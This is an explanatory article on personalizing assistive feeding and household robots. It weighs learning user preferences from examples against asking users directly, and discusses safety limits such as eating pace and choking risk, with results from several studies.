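# Personalizing assistive robots: learning from a few examples or asking the user, and what each means for safety

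## Assistive robots, their users, and what there is to personalize

An assistive robot is a machine that physically helps a person with a disability or frailty do daily tasks such as eating, dressing or fetching things. The person it helps is the care recipient. The caregiver is the relative, nurse or paid aide who would otherwise do the work, and who usually knows much of how the care recipient likes it done. A new robot lacks this knowledge. Personalizing the robot means supplying it, and people disagree about whether the robot should learn it from examples or the user should state it.

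### Two robots in use

Obi, from the American company DESĪN, is a small robotic arm that holds a spoon over four bowls. According to The Robot Report, the diner presses one button to move the spoon to the bowl they want and another to make the arm scoop the food and bring it to their mouth. Someone has to record the position of the diner's mouth beforehand, because the arm returns to that spot with every bite. School Health, which sells Obi, states on its product page, *Obi Robotic Feeding Device*, that diners must be able to operate the arm safely and to chew and swallow without help.

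Fairman, Osal and colleagues (2026), in *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, tested the third generation of the arm in a one-week trial in homes, schools and clinics, with at least five meals per user. The 15 users in the results were between 7 and 67 years old and had severe impairments of both arms, most often from cerebral palsy. Therapists and other providers rated how impaired each person was at self-feeding, from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete impairment), and the average fell from 3.80 to 0.60. DESĪN sponsored the trial and nobody has validated the scale, so the size of the drop matters less than the fact that people who could barely feed themselves, or could not at all, did so with the arm.

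Obi users still need someone nearby. In Victoria, Canada, a charity has bought five of the arms, at about $10,000 each, for two long-term care centres, according to the news site Infobae. Residents who use them stay under observation and can call for help. They must also be attentive enough to follow what the arm is doing, which rules out some people in long-term care.

Stretch is a wheeled robot with a mast, a telescoping arm and a gripper. Its maker, Hello Robot, released the fourth version in May 2026 for $29,950 and has been testing the robot with people who have severe mobility impairments. They control it with a phone app to fetch a drink, close the blinds or feed themselves. Henry Evans, a long-time tester, is paralysed, cannot speak and types about 15 words a minute.

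The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes another Stretch 4, which a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in a New Hampshire apartment. Its user, Brian Marquis, is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. The robot rolls out several times a day to remind him to eat, drink or exercise. Its care protocol, posted on the wall, includes washing prompts that start only after he has entered the bathroom. His wife, Brenda, now leaves him with the robot while she buys groceries.

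That seems to conflict with Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide*, unless laboratory staff are watching remotely. The company restricts the robot to research in controlled indoor environments, says it is not certified for consumers to use at home, and requires an experienced researcher to monitor it at all times. Its chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told The Robot Report that the team was still building the safety layer and would not call the robot safety-certified.

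### Three levels at which a robot can adapt

A robot that has just given someone a bite of food may next have to give them a drink. Its task plan is the sequence of actions for this, with their settings: put down the fork, pick up the cup, bring the cup to the mouth. Adapting the plan means adding, dropping or reordering actions, for instance by having the robot ask before it lifts the cup. Motion, the level below the plan, is the path the arm takes. The cup can come from the left or the right, and stop closer to the lips or further away. Control, which is lower still, determines how fast the arm travels along the path, how hard it presses, and how easily it gives way when somebody pushes it.

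A robot can often meet the same preference at more than one level. A diner who wants a clear view of a companion across the table could have the robot withdraw its arm after every bite, which changes the plan, or approach from the side, which changes the motion. So a request does not always specify what the robot should change.

Canal, Alenyà and Torras, in *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, divide users' preferences in a similar way, but into two groups. Decision-making preferences help the robot choose among actions that would all reach the goal, and configuration preferences set how it performs the chosen action. In their example of fitting a shoe, decision-making preferences help the robot choose among three ways of inserting the foot and two ways of letting go, and decide whether to tell the user what is coming. Configuration preferences set the speed and force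 of the insertion.

The decision-making group covers communication and context. Communication means how much the robot tells the user, how much it asks, and whether it may ask the user to shift position. Context includes the user's cognitive and motor limitations, personal tastes, the time of day, the place and who else is present. The configuration group covers distance, timing, speed, force and the robot's social manner. Canal and colleagues describe this manner with the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, so a user could in principle ask for a more extraverted robot.

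Two further distinctions do most of the practical work. A primary preference applies directly, while a modifier says when another preference holds. A global preference covers most tasks, and a specific one covers a single task and wins if the two conflict. To show this, the taxonomy comes with an invented user, "Aunt Mery", who is 80, has lower back pain and is recovering from a broken right arm. These are some of her wishes, sorted here by the three levels:

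| Task | Actions (task plan) | Path (motion) | Speed and force (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Remind her about her pills after lunch | Come from the left in the kitchen, from the right in the dining room | Slow in the morning |
| Shoe fitting | Left foot first | Approach from the left | Slower at night |
| Coat dressing | Injured right arm first, or both arms together if a caregiver helps | Start low and from one side | Low force on the right sleeve |

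Very few of Mery's preferences are fixed. She can hold her foot up for 30 seconds when she is alone but for a minute when a relative is there to help. She likes a robot that jokes, though it should be polite in front of visitors. A robot that stored one value for each setting would have the wrong settings for part of every day. Mery is fictional, and Canal and colleagues built the taxonomy from their own experience and intuition, along with comments from care providers and potential users. The taxonomy provides a good vocabulary for sorting preferences, but no evidence about which ones are common.

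### What 21 care recipients asked for

Before finishing the *FEAST* feeding system, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 care recipients. Nineteen were recruits from around the United States, aged 20 to 62, with conditions including cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. The other two were "community researchers", people with disabilities who helped design the system and are co-authors. Some of the recruits had never used a feeding robot, while one had owned a mechanical self-feeder for more than 20 years.

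The sessions were 90-minute video calls that caregivers could join. Participants watched short films of the team's robot in staged mealtime scenes and then discussed them. In one sequence, the robot held food just outside a person's mouth, and the person leaned forward to take it. Next, the robot failed to feed someone with very little neck movement. In the last film, it fed that same person by placing the food inside their mouth. The interviewers then asked how the participant's own abilities might affect what they needed from the robot, and about their habits and the settings in which they usually eat.

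Jenamani and colleagues sorted the answers into 46 types of request in seven categories: mealtime tasks, signals from the person to the robot, signals from the robot to the person, hardware, picking up food, bringing it to the mouth, and a miscellaneous group that includes speed. Several of the 46 are for abilities the robot either has or lacks, such as keeping food warm or picking up finger food, and personalization can't supply those. Others are preferences, such as bite size, how close the fork stops, and whether the robot speaks or beeps.

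Within a single type, people could want opposite things. One participant wanted the robot "as fast as it could go", perhaps until the last moments of its approach to the head. Another told the interviewers, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly." A third thought the robot should pick the bites itself at social meals, so the diner wouldn't have to specify each one, whereas a fourth said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen felt like losing control. No factory default suits both people in either pair. People also differ in the controls that suit them. UW CREATE (2024), an accessibility centre at the University of Washington, summarizes research on an earlier Stretch in which no single layout of the remote-control interface satisfied every user.

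Participants also expected their answers to go out of date. They said they had less energy at some times of day, and one pointed out that the robot would need updating as the disease progressed.

The films all showed one team's robot at the table, which probably shaped what people thought to ask for. Nobody interviewed was over 62, so the interviews leave out many of the people who live in care homes like those in Victoria.

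### Preference, bodily need and safety limit

The request from the participant with the "trach" looks like any other speed setting, but such a request could reflect a preference, a bodily need or a safety limit. A preference is a user's wish about how the robot does a task, where several ways would be acceptable to someone. A bodily need comes from what the person's body can and cannot do. A safety limit is a bound on the robot's behaviour that no preference may override. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if the robot ignores them. Ignoring a preference annoys the user, ignoring a need makes the task fail or hurt, and ignoring a safety limit may injure somebody.

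A tracheostomy is a surgical opening through the front of the neck into the windpipe, and people who have one often have difficulty swallowing. "Slowly" could therefore be a preference, a need and a limit at once. It may be a preference, since many people enjoy an unhurried meal, as Aunt Mery does in the morning. It is plainly a need, because the participant said "have to". It also calls for a limit, because eating too fast can cause choking or aspiration, which is food or liquid entering the airway. The Massachusetts Department of Developmental Services (2025) lists eating too fast among the common causes of both, together with overfilling the mouth, distraction, food of the wrong size and poor supervision. That guidance concerns the people the department supports, not tracheostomy patients in particular, but the same mechanism applies.

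"Slow" can also describe either the arm's movement or the pace of the meal. An arm that moves slowly but offers the next spoonful at once would meet the "slow" control setting and still rush the eater. This person needs a longer pause between bites, which is part of the task plan.

Canal and colleagues deliberately classify bodily constraints as preferences, so someone who cannot move the right arm will "prefer" not to use it. This keeps the scheme simple, but it can cause a problem because specific preferences override global ones. If "slow" is entered as a global preference, a later "faster at lunch" overrides it, which is harmless for Aunt Mery but possibly dangerous for the participant with the tracheostomy. To guard against this, they require the robot to be safe as delivered and say the user should not be able to change the safety level.

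That works for limits that are the same for everyone. But a pace that is safe for the participant who wanted speed may be unsafe for the one with the tracheostomy, so somebody has to set that limit for each person. This already happens with distance limits. When Jenamani and colleagues later took their robot into two homes, they initially set it to bring a utensil no closer than 7 centimetres to the outside of the mouth. One user needed it closer, so the team lowered the limit to 6 centimetres during the first meal.

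### What can go wrong

The risk of choking depends partly on things the robot does not control. Fairman and colleagues stress that someone must cut the food into suitable pieces and choose textures the user can swallow. They note that caregivers do not always take in the instructions for doing this.

Force in the mouth is a hazard mainly for people who cannot lean forward, because the robot has to put the utensil between their teeth. Jenamani and colleagues fitted their fork to a holder with a deliberate weak point that snaps under too much force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth.

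A mistake in perception can cause a collision. For example, a camera may detect the head of a caregiver standing behind the user, and the arm then moves toward the wrong face. A mobile robot's weight and height add further risks. Hello Robot warns that its Stretch robot can topple onto a person or crush a hand. It says the lift could theoretically exert over 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, although the software normally stops the lift well before that. Canal and colleagues observe that sudden fast movements may also scare a user. A user who flinches with a fork at their lips could be injured.

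Documented injuries are hard to find, but near misses are easier to find. In the home trial of the FEAST system, the robot fell after giving one user a drink, and the team cut short another of that user's meals because of a fall. The team recorded no injury, suspected a voltage drop, and ran further tests before continuing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), Evans, who has tested robots at home for about 15 years, says the emergency stop "gets used surprisingly often."

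Obi's record is cleaner. Fairman and colleagues report no adverse events in their trial and none in the major regulatory databases. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a week without incident among 15 users is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 18% of users a week, and the databases contain only reported incidents.

### Two ways to find out what a user wants

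Implicit adaptation means inferring a preference from examples, corrections or observed behaviour, without the user stating it. An example may be a demonstration, a recorded instance of the task done the way the user wants it, such as a caregiver guiding the robot's arm along the path that suits a stiff shoulder. A user may correct the robot by pushing the arm away from their face. The robot may also observe what people do. One person in the Obi trial tipped out food they did not want and gave themselves another choice. A robot that learned from this would have to infer whether the person disliked that food, was full, or had too much on the spoon. All implicit methods have to infer what the user wants from what happened.

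With explicit preference input, the user states the preference. They can choose a setting, such as low, medium or high speed, rate something the robot has just done, or pick between two ways of bringing the spoon. They can also use an ordinary sentence, which a language model (an AI model that processes text) turns into settings. Here too, the input has to be interpreted before the robot can act on it. "Faster" might mean a quicker arm or a shorter wait between bites, and the robot, or whoever designed its menu, has to decide which.

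## The case for learning from a few examples

People who favour implicit adaptation point out that users can't put much of what they want into words. Most diners know when they are ready for the next bite, but few could write down the rule they follow. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) describes this sense of timing as largely subconscious. If this is right, asking diners about their timing won't help much.

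Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people "leak" information about their wishes all the time. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away probably wants it to move differently next time too. Someone who switches the robot off in a panic gives strong evidence that whatever it was about to do was a bad idea. Even shoes lined up by the front door are evidence of what people want, because someone took the trouble to line them up.

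Stating every preference is also tiring. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) asked five older adults which household jobs they would hand to a robot, and under what conditions. Stating those wishes as explicit rules would have taken an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations, which is not much better than answering a separate question each time. Writing that many rules would be a lot of typing for Henry Evans, the Stretch tester, who types about 15 words a minute.

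Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, adds that answers collected away from the task may be wrong. People asked to choose between imagined alternatives may choose differently when they are loading the dishwasher. Their wishes can also change once they see what the robot does. Newman prefers that the robot learn from what people do during the task, such as where they look, how they move a joystick and which of the robot's mistakes they correct. Such a robot could also adapt as a user's condition changes, without anyone having to update a setting.

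### From examples to probabilities

Imagine a diner who sets the speed of each bite with a button. The robot has recorded three bites, all slow and all while the diner was talking to a friend. The diner may like slow bites always, or only while talking.

The robot begins with a prior, which is the probability it gives each preference before it has any examples. For each example it then considers what else the diner could have done, which here means a fast bite, and scores both options under each preference. Researchers call this score the reward, R. The diner will usually pick the option with the higher reward, though not always. In the model that Jeon and colleagues use, the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward. Multiplying over all the examples gives:

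P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(βR(xᵢ, θ)) / Σₓ′ exp(βR(x′, θ)) ]

Here θ is a candidate preference, P(θ) is its prior, and x₁ to xₙ are the examples. The sum on the right runs over every option x′ the diner had for that bite. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 100%.

The remaining symbol, β, measures how reliably the diner's choices follow their preference. When β is zero, the diner chooses at random and the examples carry no information. As β rises, each choice is stronger evidence of that preference, until a single example rules out every preference under which another option would have been better.

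Suppose each preference gives a reward of 1 to a bite at the right speed and 0 to a bite at the wrong one, and β is about 2.2. The diner then picks the speed that suits them 90% of the time. With equal priors, the calculation goes like this:

| Evidence so far | "Always slow" | "Slow only while talking" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Three slow bites during conversation | 50% | 50% |
| The same three, then one fast bite in silence | 10% | 90% |

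The first three bites don't change the probability of either preference, because both predict them equally well. Under each preference, the likelihood of the three bites is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A hundred more slow bites during conversation wouldn't change the probabilities either. The fast bite in silence has a likelihood of 0.1 under "always slow" and 0.9 under "slow only while talking", so it raises the probability of the second preference to 90%. An example helps only when the candidate preferences predict different behavior, so how accurately a robot infers a preference from three demonstrations depends partly on which three it gets.

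The value of β matters a lot for the people these robots are meant to help. A diner with a tremor might press the wrong button one time in three, which corresponds to a β of about 0.7. The same fast bite should then move the second preference to only 67%. If the robot keeps β at 2.2 for this diner, it will treat accidental presses as preferences.

The robot also needs to know which options the user was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody shows the user a list, the robot has to guess the alternatives and may guess wrong. The interview participant with the tracheostomy has to eat slowly. A robot that assumed they could just as easily have eaten fast would mistake a bodily need for a preference. The robot's list of candidate preferences can also be incomplete. If the diner above slows down only when the soup is hot, and nobody has included that possibility, the robot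 won't learn it no matter how many bites it observes.

The same formula covers behaviour that looks nothing like a demonstration, as long as the robot can translate it into movements. When someone presses the off button, the robot can compare the movement it was going to complete with the one it actually made, which stops partway and stays still. By pressing the button, the person chose the second. When someone pushes the arm, the robot can bend the rest of its planned path smoothly through the point where they pushed it, and treat the new path as the one they chose.

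### Starting from what other people want

A robot that starts at 50/50 ignores everything known about other diners. If four out of five diners slow down only while they talk, it could start with 80% on that preference. The three slow bites would still not change the odds, but the fast bite in silence would now raise them to 97%. If a diner really does like every bite slow, the robot can easily correct its starting assumption in this example, since one slow bite in silence puts "always slow" ahead at 69%. A more lopsided prior is harder to correct, and data from other people is the poorest guide for people with rare conditions.

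Researchers often train a neural network on data from many people and then adjust it to one person. Chen, Zhao and Simmons, in *Learning Human Preferences for Personalized Assistance in Household Tasks*, give a reason not to train on the individual alone. They generated artificial salad-making sequences from videos of 25 people, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into three groups. They hypothesized that people either make the dressing first, prepare the vegetables first, or switch between the two. A network trained on all the data predicted the next step correctly 57% of the time. Separate networks, each trained on one small set of examples, were correct 21% of the time, probably because they memorized those examples. Chen, Zhao and Simmons therefore proposed training a network on everyone's data and then fine-tuning it on three demonstrations from each new person. Chen (2023), in *Learning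 Task Preferences from Real-World Data*, later tested two methods of this general kind with human participants in a real kitchen.

But the general model isn't enough by itself either. Newman trained one on people's eye movements and joystick commands to recognize what they were doing as they steered a robot arm in a mock feeding task. Its accuracy varied widely from one new person to the next.

Newman kept the large general model but added a much simpler one at the end that can update after every correction. In a simulated dishwasher-loading task, when the robot put an object in the wrong place, the user moved it, and the robot applied that correction to the next similar object. The combined system started about as well as the large model and adapted about as fast as the simple one. When the simulated user's preferences suddenly changed, the combined system did better than either model immediately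 afterwards, although in the largest test environment the large model recovered sooner.

Language models offer another starting point because their training text describes many households. TidyBot (Wu et al., 2023) was an early example. According to *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), TidyBot's language model inferred general sorting rules from written examples of a user's preferences, and a robot then used those rules to tidy up. Given examples of a wool jumper and a scarf in one drawer and a cotton shirt in another, such a model might infer that warm clothes go together and assign gloves to the first drawer. A purely statistical learner would need many more examples to do this, because it starts with no information about what jumpers and gloves have in common.

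Newman tested a similar approach on table setting, giving models examples of how one person had laid a table and having them lay the next one. The best method that used no privileged information did about as well as a human baseline. It still did not match people's preferences exactly, so Newman went on to study learning from corrections.

### Which jobs the robot should take over

Patel and Chernova interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household jobs each. For each job, the interviewees said whether a Stretch robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone. Agreement between them averaged 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. One was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because they trusted it to follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves.

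Their system, TAACo, looks for the reasons behind such answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rates each part of a job on concepts such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a chore is. A small network, trained only on one person's feedback, learns how these ratings relate to what that person wants. If someone won't let the robot cook pasta because they are particular about food, TAACo can infer that they would also rather cook their own omelette.

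After feedback on 40 jobs, TAACo predicted the right response to a new job 71% of the time. A system that applied explicit rules drawn from the same feedback was right 46% of the time, mostly because it defaulted to doing the job at once. TAACo also beat GPT-4 working alone by 16%, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that margin is weak evidence of how a current model would perform with the same 40 answers.

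The kinds of mistake matter more than the overall score. TAACo mostly erred by leaving jobs undone, but 9% of the time it would have done something the user had meant to forbid. That might be tolerable for laundry, but one participant said the robot should never operate the stove because of the fire risk, and nobody should leave that prohibition to a predictor that scores 71%. Another participant did not want the robot to touch their pet. The robot could not learn this because its training examples included neither of the two pet-grooming jobs.

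TAACo also relies more on explicit feedback than it seems to, because its users responded in words and often explained their answers. The explanations helped, since accuracy dropped from 71% to 64% when Patel and Chernova stopped training on them. So the system supports the claim that users need not state everything, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn their preferences without any verbal feedback.

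PARAssist comes closer to that. Aliasghari and Nejat's robot observes which tasks a user does alone and which they ask for help with. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, including overhead reaching, bending and grip strength. A simple statistical model then learns which demands go with requests for help. This second model uses only the last seven days of data, so the robot can adjust if, for example, the user's shoulder gets worse.

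To test this, Aliasghari and Nejat gave the system videos of a user at home, together with eight clear requests for help. In one version the user asked for help whenever a job meant reaching high, in another whenever it meant bending down, and in a third whenever it meant lifting something heavy. Each version ended with the same vague request, "help me with the laundry." The most common suggestion was different each time:

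- After the requests about reaching, the robot offered to fetch a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer.
- After the requests about bending, it offered to pick up a sock from the floor.
- After the requests about lifting, it offered to bring the detergent.

They ran each of the three versions ten times. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted the user's pattern and helped to start the wash in 9, 10 and 10 of the runs. When they removed the learned preferences, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of the 10 reaching runs and 6 of the 10 lifting runs. So personalization improved the suggestions, at least in those two cases.

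The robot took about a minute to make its suggestions. A faster setting cut this to 20 to 24 seconds, but then the lifting version succeeded in only 7 of 10 runs. Some suggestions were impossible, such as putting detergent on top of a washer that had a dryer stacked on it. Since the user chooses from the suggestions before the robot acts, a bad suggestion mostly wastes time.

Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet run a user study, and their test histories were much tidier than real life. A real user might ask for help with the laundry because their back hurts, because they are late, or because they hate laundry. The method also needs examples of both tasks the user wanted help with and tasks they did alone, so someone who does almost nothing unaided gives the robot very little to compare with their requests.

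### What timing reveals

WAFFLE deals with when to offer the next bite, a preference that users would struggle to put into words. The diner wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which together pick up head movements, chewing and talking. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the latest second of data to predict the time until the next bite. The arm moves forward if the prediction is below a threshold, normally six seconds, and stops otherwise.

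Padmanabha and colleagues trained the network on 14 people without motor impairments, who sat strapped into a wheelchair and ate with an Obi. Six moved the arm themselves by holding down a button. The other eight believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher secretly controlled it and watched for the cues a caregiver would use.

The resulting predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds from always guessing the average waiting time. But the robot does not need very accurate predictions, because it can stop when the diner starts chewing and continue when they finish.

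Another 15 people without impairments compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouth and one that fed them every 45 seconds. These are the numbers who found the timing appropriate:

| Method | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Open mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

WAFFLE never clearly beat both alternatives at once on this measure. Its advantage was clearer in people's preferences, with 87% ranking it first overall. Many disliked the alternative that made them turn to the robot and open their mouth for every bite, especially during a conversation. WAFFLE also had lapses, and one participant complained that it was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk."

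Padmanabha and colleagues then tested the system in the homes of two people with motor impairments, using the FEAST robot instead of the Obi. Both found the timing appropriate, whether they ate alone or with others. One of them, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, said, "I didn't have to think about it." She also thought it did better than her caregivers, who tend to watch television instead of watching her. This is the most persuasive evidence for implicit adaptation, but it comes from two people and a few meals.

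However, users can change the threshold on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number makes the robot more assertive. The woman chose 5, and the other participant, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, chose 1. The sensors could detect when each of them was chewing, but the researchers learned how assertive the robot should be by letting them choose.

Timing can also indicate how strongly someone feels. If a user picks a slow approach over a fast one ten times out of ten, the robot knows which they prefer but has little idea by how much. This matters when two preferences conflict and the robot has to give one up. People generally decide faster when their preference is strong, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turns this into a formula. It relies on a psychological model in which people accumulate evidence for each option until they reach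 a threshold, which is higher for more cautious people:

strength of preference ÷ threshold = average choice ÷ average decision time

Each choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Ten identical choices that take one second each give a value of 1, and ten that take two seconds each give 0.5. For the same person, the first preference is therefore twice as strong, even though the choices are the same.

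In simulations based on three sets of real people's choices and response times, the method identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone. It helped most when preferences were strong and made little difference when they were weak. Li's 2025 MIT thesis, *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, applies the idea to assistive robots and reports up to 55% fewer errors in simulation.

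For many care recipients, though, a slow answer may not be a sign of doubt. Someone who operates a switch with their head needs time to reach it, and a spasm can add several seconds. The 2024 method assumes that this extra time is constant for each person. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by comparing response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person or one session. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a method that used choices alone.

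Comparing a user's response times only with their own corrects for a person who is always slow, but not for a spasm that delays a single answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that small errors in modelling response times will not bias the result, but a delay of several seconds may not count as small.

A robot can also learn from when someone interrupts it. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a network to predict when people would step in to correct a robot arm, given where they wanted it to go. They then used those predictions to infer the goal from the moment a person stepped in. Adding timing to the position and direction of the push improved early guesses about the goal but did little for finer constraints. A feeding robot might therefore learn sooner that the user wants the cup and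 not the fork, without learning much about how close to their lips the cup should stop.

However, the same group found in earlier work that people tend to step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. An early correction may therefore reflect what the user thinks of the robot as well as what they want from it.

### Users who cannot demonstrate the task

People who can't feed or dress themselves can't show a robot how to do it, which is the obvious difficulty with learning from demonstrations. Aliasghari and Nejat make this point about older adults with limited mobility, and it applies even more to people paralysed from the neck down.

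One reply is that someone else can demonstrate. A caregiver who has dressed a person every morning for years knows which arm goes in first and how far the shoulder will bend. But the demonstration shows how the caregiver does the task, which may reflect their own sore back or being in a hurry. The woman in the WAFFLE trial would probably not have wanted a robot to copy caregivers who offer her food while she is talking. The formula would then infer the caregiver's preferences with high confidence, instead of the user's.

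WAFFLE suggests a better reply, which is to learn the general skill from people who can provide examples and leave only the adjustment to the user. It worked for both people with motor impairments, even though none of its training data came from anyone with such an impairment. It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Strapping a healthy person into a wheelchair limits their movement but does not reproduce a tremor, a weak swallow or involuntary head movements, all of which could change what the sensors pick up.

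A third possibility is to learn from whatever the person can do. Aliasghari and Nejat describe a 2019 dressing system for which users moved their restricted arm at random, and the robot built a model of how far the arm could move and which positions were comfortable. People who can nod or turn their head can signal to the robot, which can learn to detect these gestures from a few recorded examples. Others can comment on what the robot does without performing the task themselves, as Patel and Chernova's participants did.

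These replies answer much of the objection, but each works best for people who still have some movement or speech. The less someone can do, the fewer examples they provide and the more the robot must rely on its prior. A person who can only blink, for instance, can't push the robot's arm away when it makes a mistake.

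## The case for asking users what they want

Someone who can only blink may still be able to pick "slower" from a menu, using a switch that detects blinks, so the robot doesn't have to infer anything from how they move. Benjamin Howe, one of the two community researchers who helped Jenamani and colleagues design FEAST, has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head and neck. He controls a tablet with a tracker that follows a reflective dot on his nose, and he used it to mute the robot, remove its confirmation screens and choose a new signal for his next sip.

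Many people who favour explicit input value this control for its own sake. One man with quadriplegia told researchers at the University of Washington that for a long time he let only his mother feed him, and would sometimes rather not eat than have anyone else do it. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me." He became the first community researcher on the feeding system described in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), but died before he could use it at home. In his view, a robot that correctly guessed when he wanted the next bite would still be making a decision he wanted to make himself. But the woman in the WAFFLE trial liked not having to think about it.

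Users can also say what they want in situations for which the robot has no examples. One sentence would have been enough to tell TAACo to leave a participant's pet alone. Users can include the reason too, so the robot wouldn't have to infer why the participant with the tracheostomy eats slowly.

Finally, stated wishes are easier to correct than inferred ones. Howe removed the confirmation screens at dinner one evening, and the next day, when he had company for lunch, he asked for them back. If the robot had inferred that he disliked them, he would have had no setting to change and would have had to behave differently until the robot's probabilities shifted.

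### Settings menus

A fixed menu gives users the least freedom of any form of explicit input. Nanavati and colleagues fitted a robot arm to a wheelchair or a hospital table, and the diner controls it from a web page on their own phone or tablet. Diners can move the three positions where the arm pauses, which are above the plate, at rest, and facing the diner before it approaches. They can set how far from the mouth the fork stops and how fast it moves there. They can also choose whether the robot waits for their input at each stage or continues by itself, for instance once it detects their face. After changing a position or speed, they can immediately try the resulting movement.

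The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the research, used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Ko is paralysed from high in the neck and controls his phone with a mouth joystick. He checked the settings at the start of every meal because the arm had to fit around his laptop and joystick, and because he alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair.

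In some lighting the robot detected faces so unreliably that Ko didn't want it to approach him by itself. He steered the arm to his mouth with a long series of commands until he realized he could set its resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. After that he needed only one button. The researchers had not anticipated this solution, and a robot learning from examples probably wouldn't have found it either, since there were no examples of it until Ko had the idea.

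Ko fed himself at all ten meals, though slowly. In an earlier trial of the same robot, he and five other people typically took 1 to 2.5 minutes per bite, while people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. Ko thought the extra time was worthwhile: "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated."

In that earlier trial, users generally felt more independent with the robot than with their caregivers, and more in charge of what they ate and when. But the researchers had deliberately not introduced the settings menu, so these ratings support letting people choose each bite, while the only evidence for the menu comes from Ko.

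Even Ko did not want to decide everything. He called the menu "the sweet spot" and said he wouldn't want to type in code. When the researchers discussed letting him define the space the arm has to work in, he told them to automate it because thinking about it made his head hurt. He also expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

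### Ratings and comparisons

Users need to know which setting they want to choose from a menu, but to give a rating they only need to judge something they have seen. For example, they might score the robot's approach from 1 to 5 or call it too slow, about right or too fast. But Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) point out in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* that people mean different things by words like "slow", so two users who give the same rating may want different speeds.

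This is one reason why researchers turned to pairwise comparisons. The robot shows two ways of bringing the spoon, and the user says which they prefer. Nobody has to agree on what "slow" means. To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers often use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive number w, its strength, and says:

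P(A chosen over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, the user should choose A three times in four. This is the previous section's choice rule for two options, with exp(βR) as the strength.

Suppose a diner picks a medium-speed approach over a fast one 75% of the time, and a fast one over a slow one 67% of the time. Strengths of 6 for medium, 2 for fast and 1 for slow fit both results. The formula then predicts that the diner would pick medium over slow 6 times in 7, or 86% of the time, although nobody has asked them to compare those two. With many options, predictions like this greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

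They hold only if the diner's choices follow one consistent order. If someone usually picks medium over fast, fast over slow, and slow over medium, no set of strengths fits. Shankar and colleagues describe a different case, in which a user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. The formula can handle this user if every combination of settings gets its own strength, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen combinations make 153 pairs, and none of the ten people with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study finished them all in the half hour allowed.

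Comparisons also leave out the reason for a choice. Someone who rejects the faster approach may be frightened of it, or may need more time to open their mouth, and the robot receives the same answer either way.

### From a remark to a rule

Plain language gives users the most freedom, and they can use it to explain their reasons. Shankar and colleagues showed ten participants videos of a Stretch robot helping to prepare a meal and let them say or type whatever they liked. Replies ranged from 4 to 226 words. The researchers give "that scared me, it's too fast!" as an example of a reaction that a robot should be able to use.

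Their system turns such a remark into a setting in three steps. First, a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts what the person said, along with their medical background, into categories that occupational therapists use, such as bodily functions, surroundings, habits and beliefs. It then writes rules, each with a default, any exceptions and a reason. One rule, for example, tells the robot to keep a medium distance but to stay further away when approaching from the side, because the user, who has had a stroke, is uncomfortable with it there. Finally, the model turns the rules for each setting into a small tree of yes-or-no questions that a robot could follow.

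The middle step is meant to distinguish people who want a slower robot because of a physical limitation from those who want one to feel safe. When Shankar and colleagues skipped this step in pilot tests, the model made serious logical errors. They have not formally compared the two versions, though, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the therapists' headings and how much from having the model work in stages.

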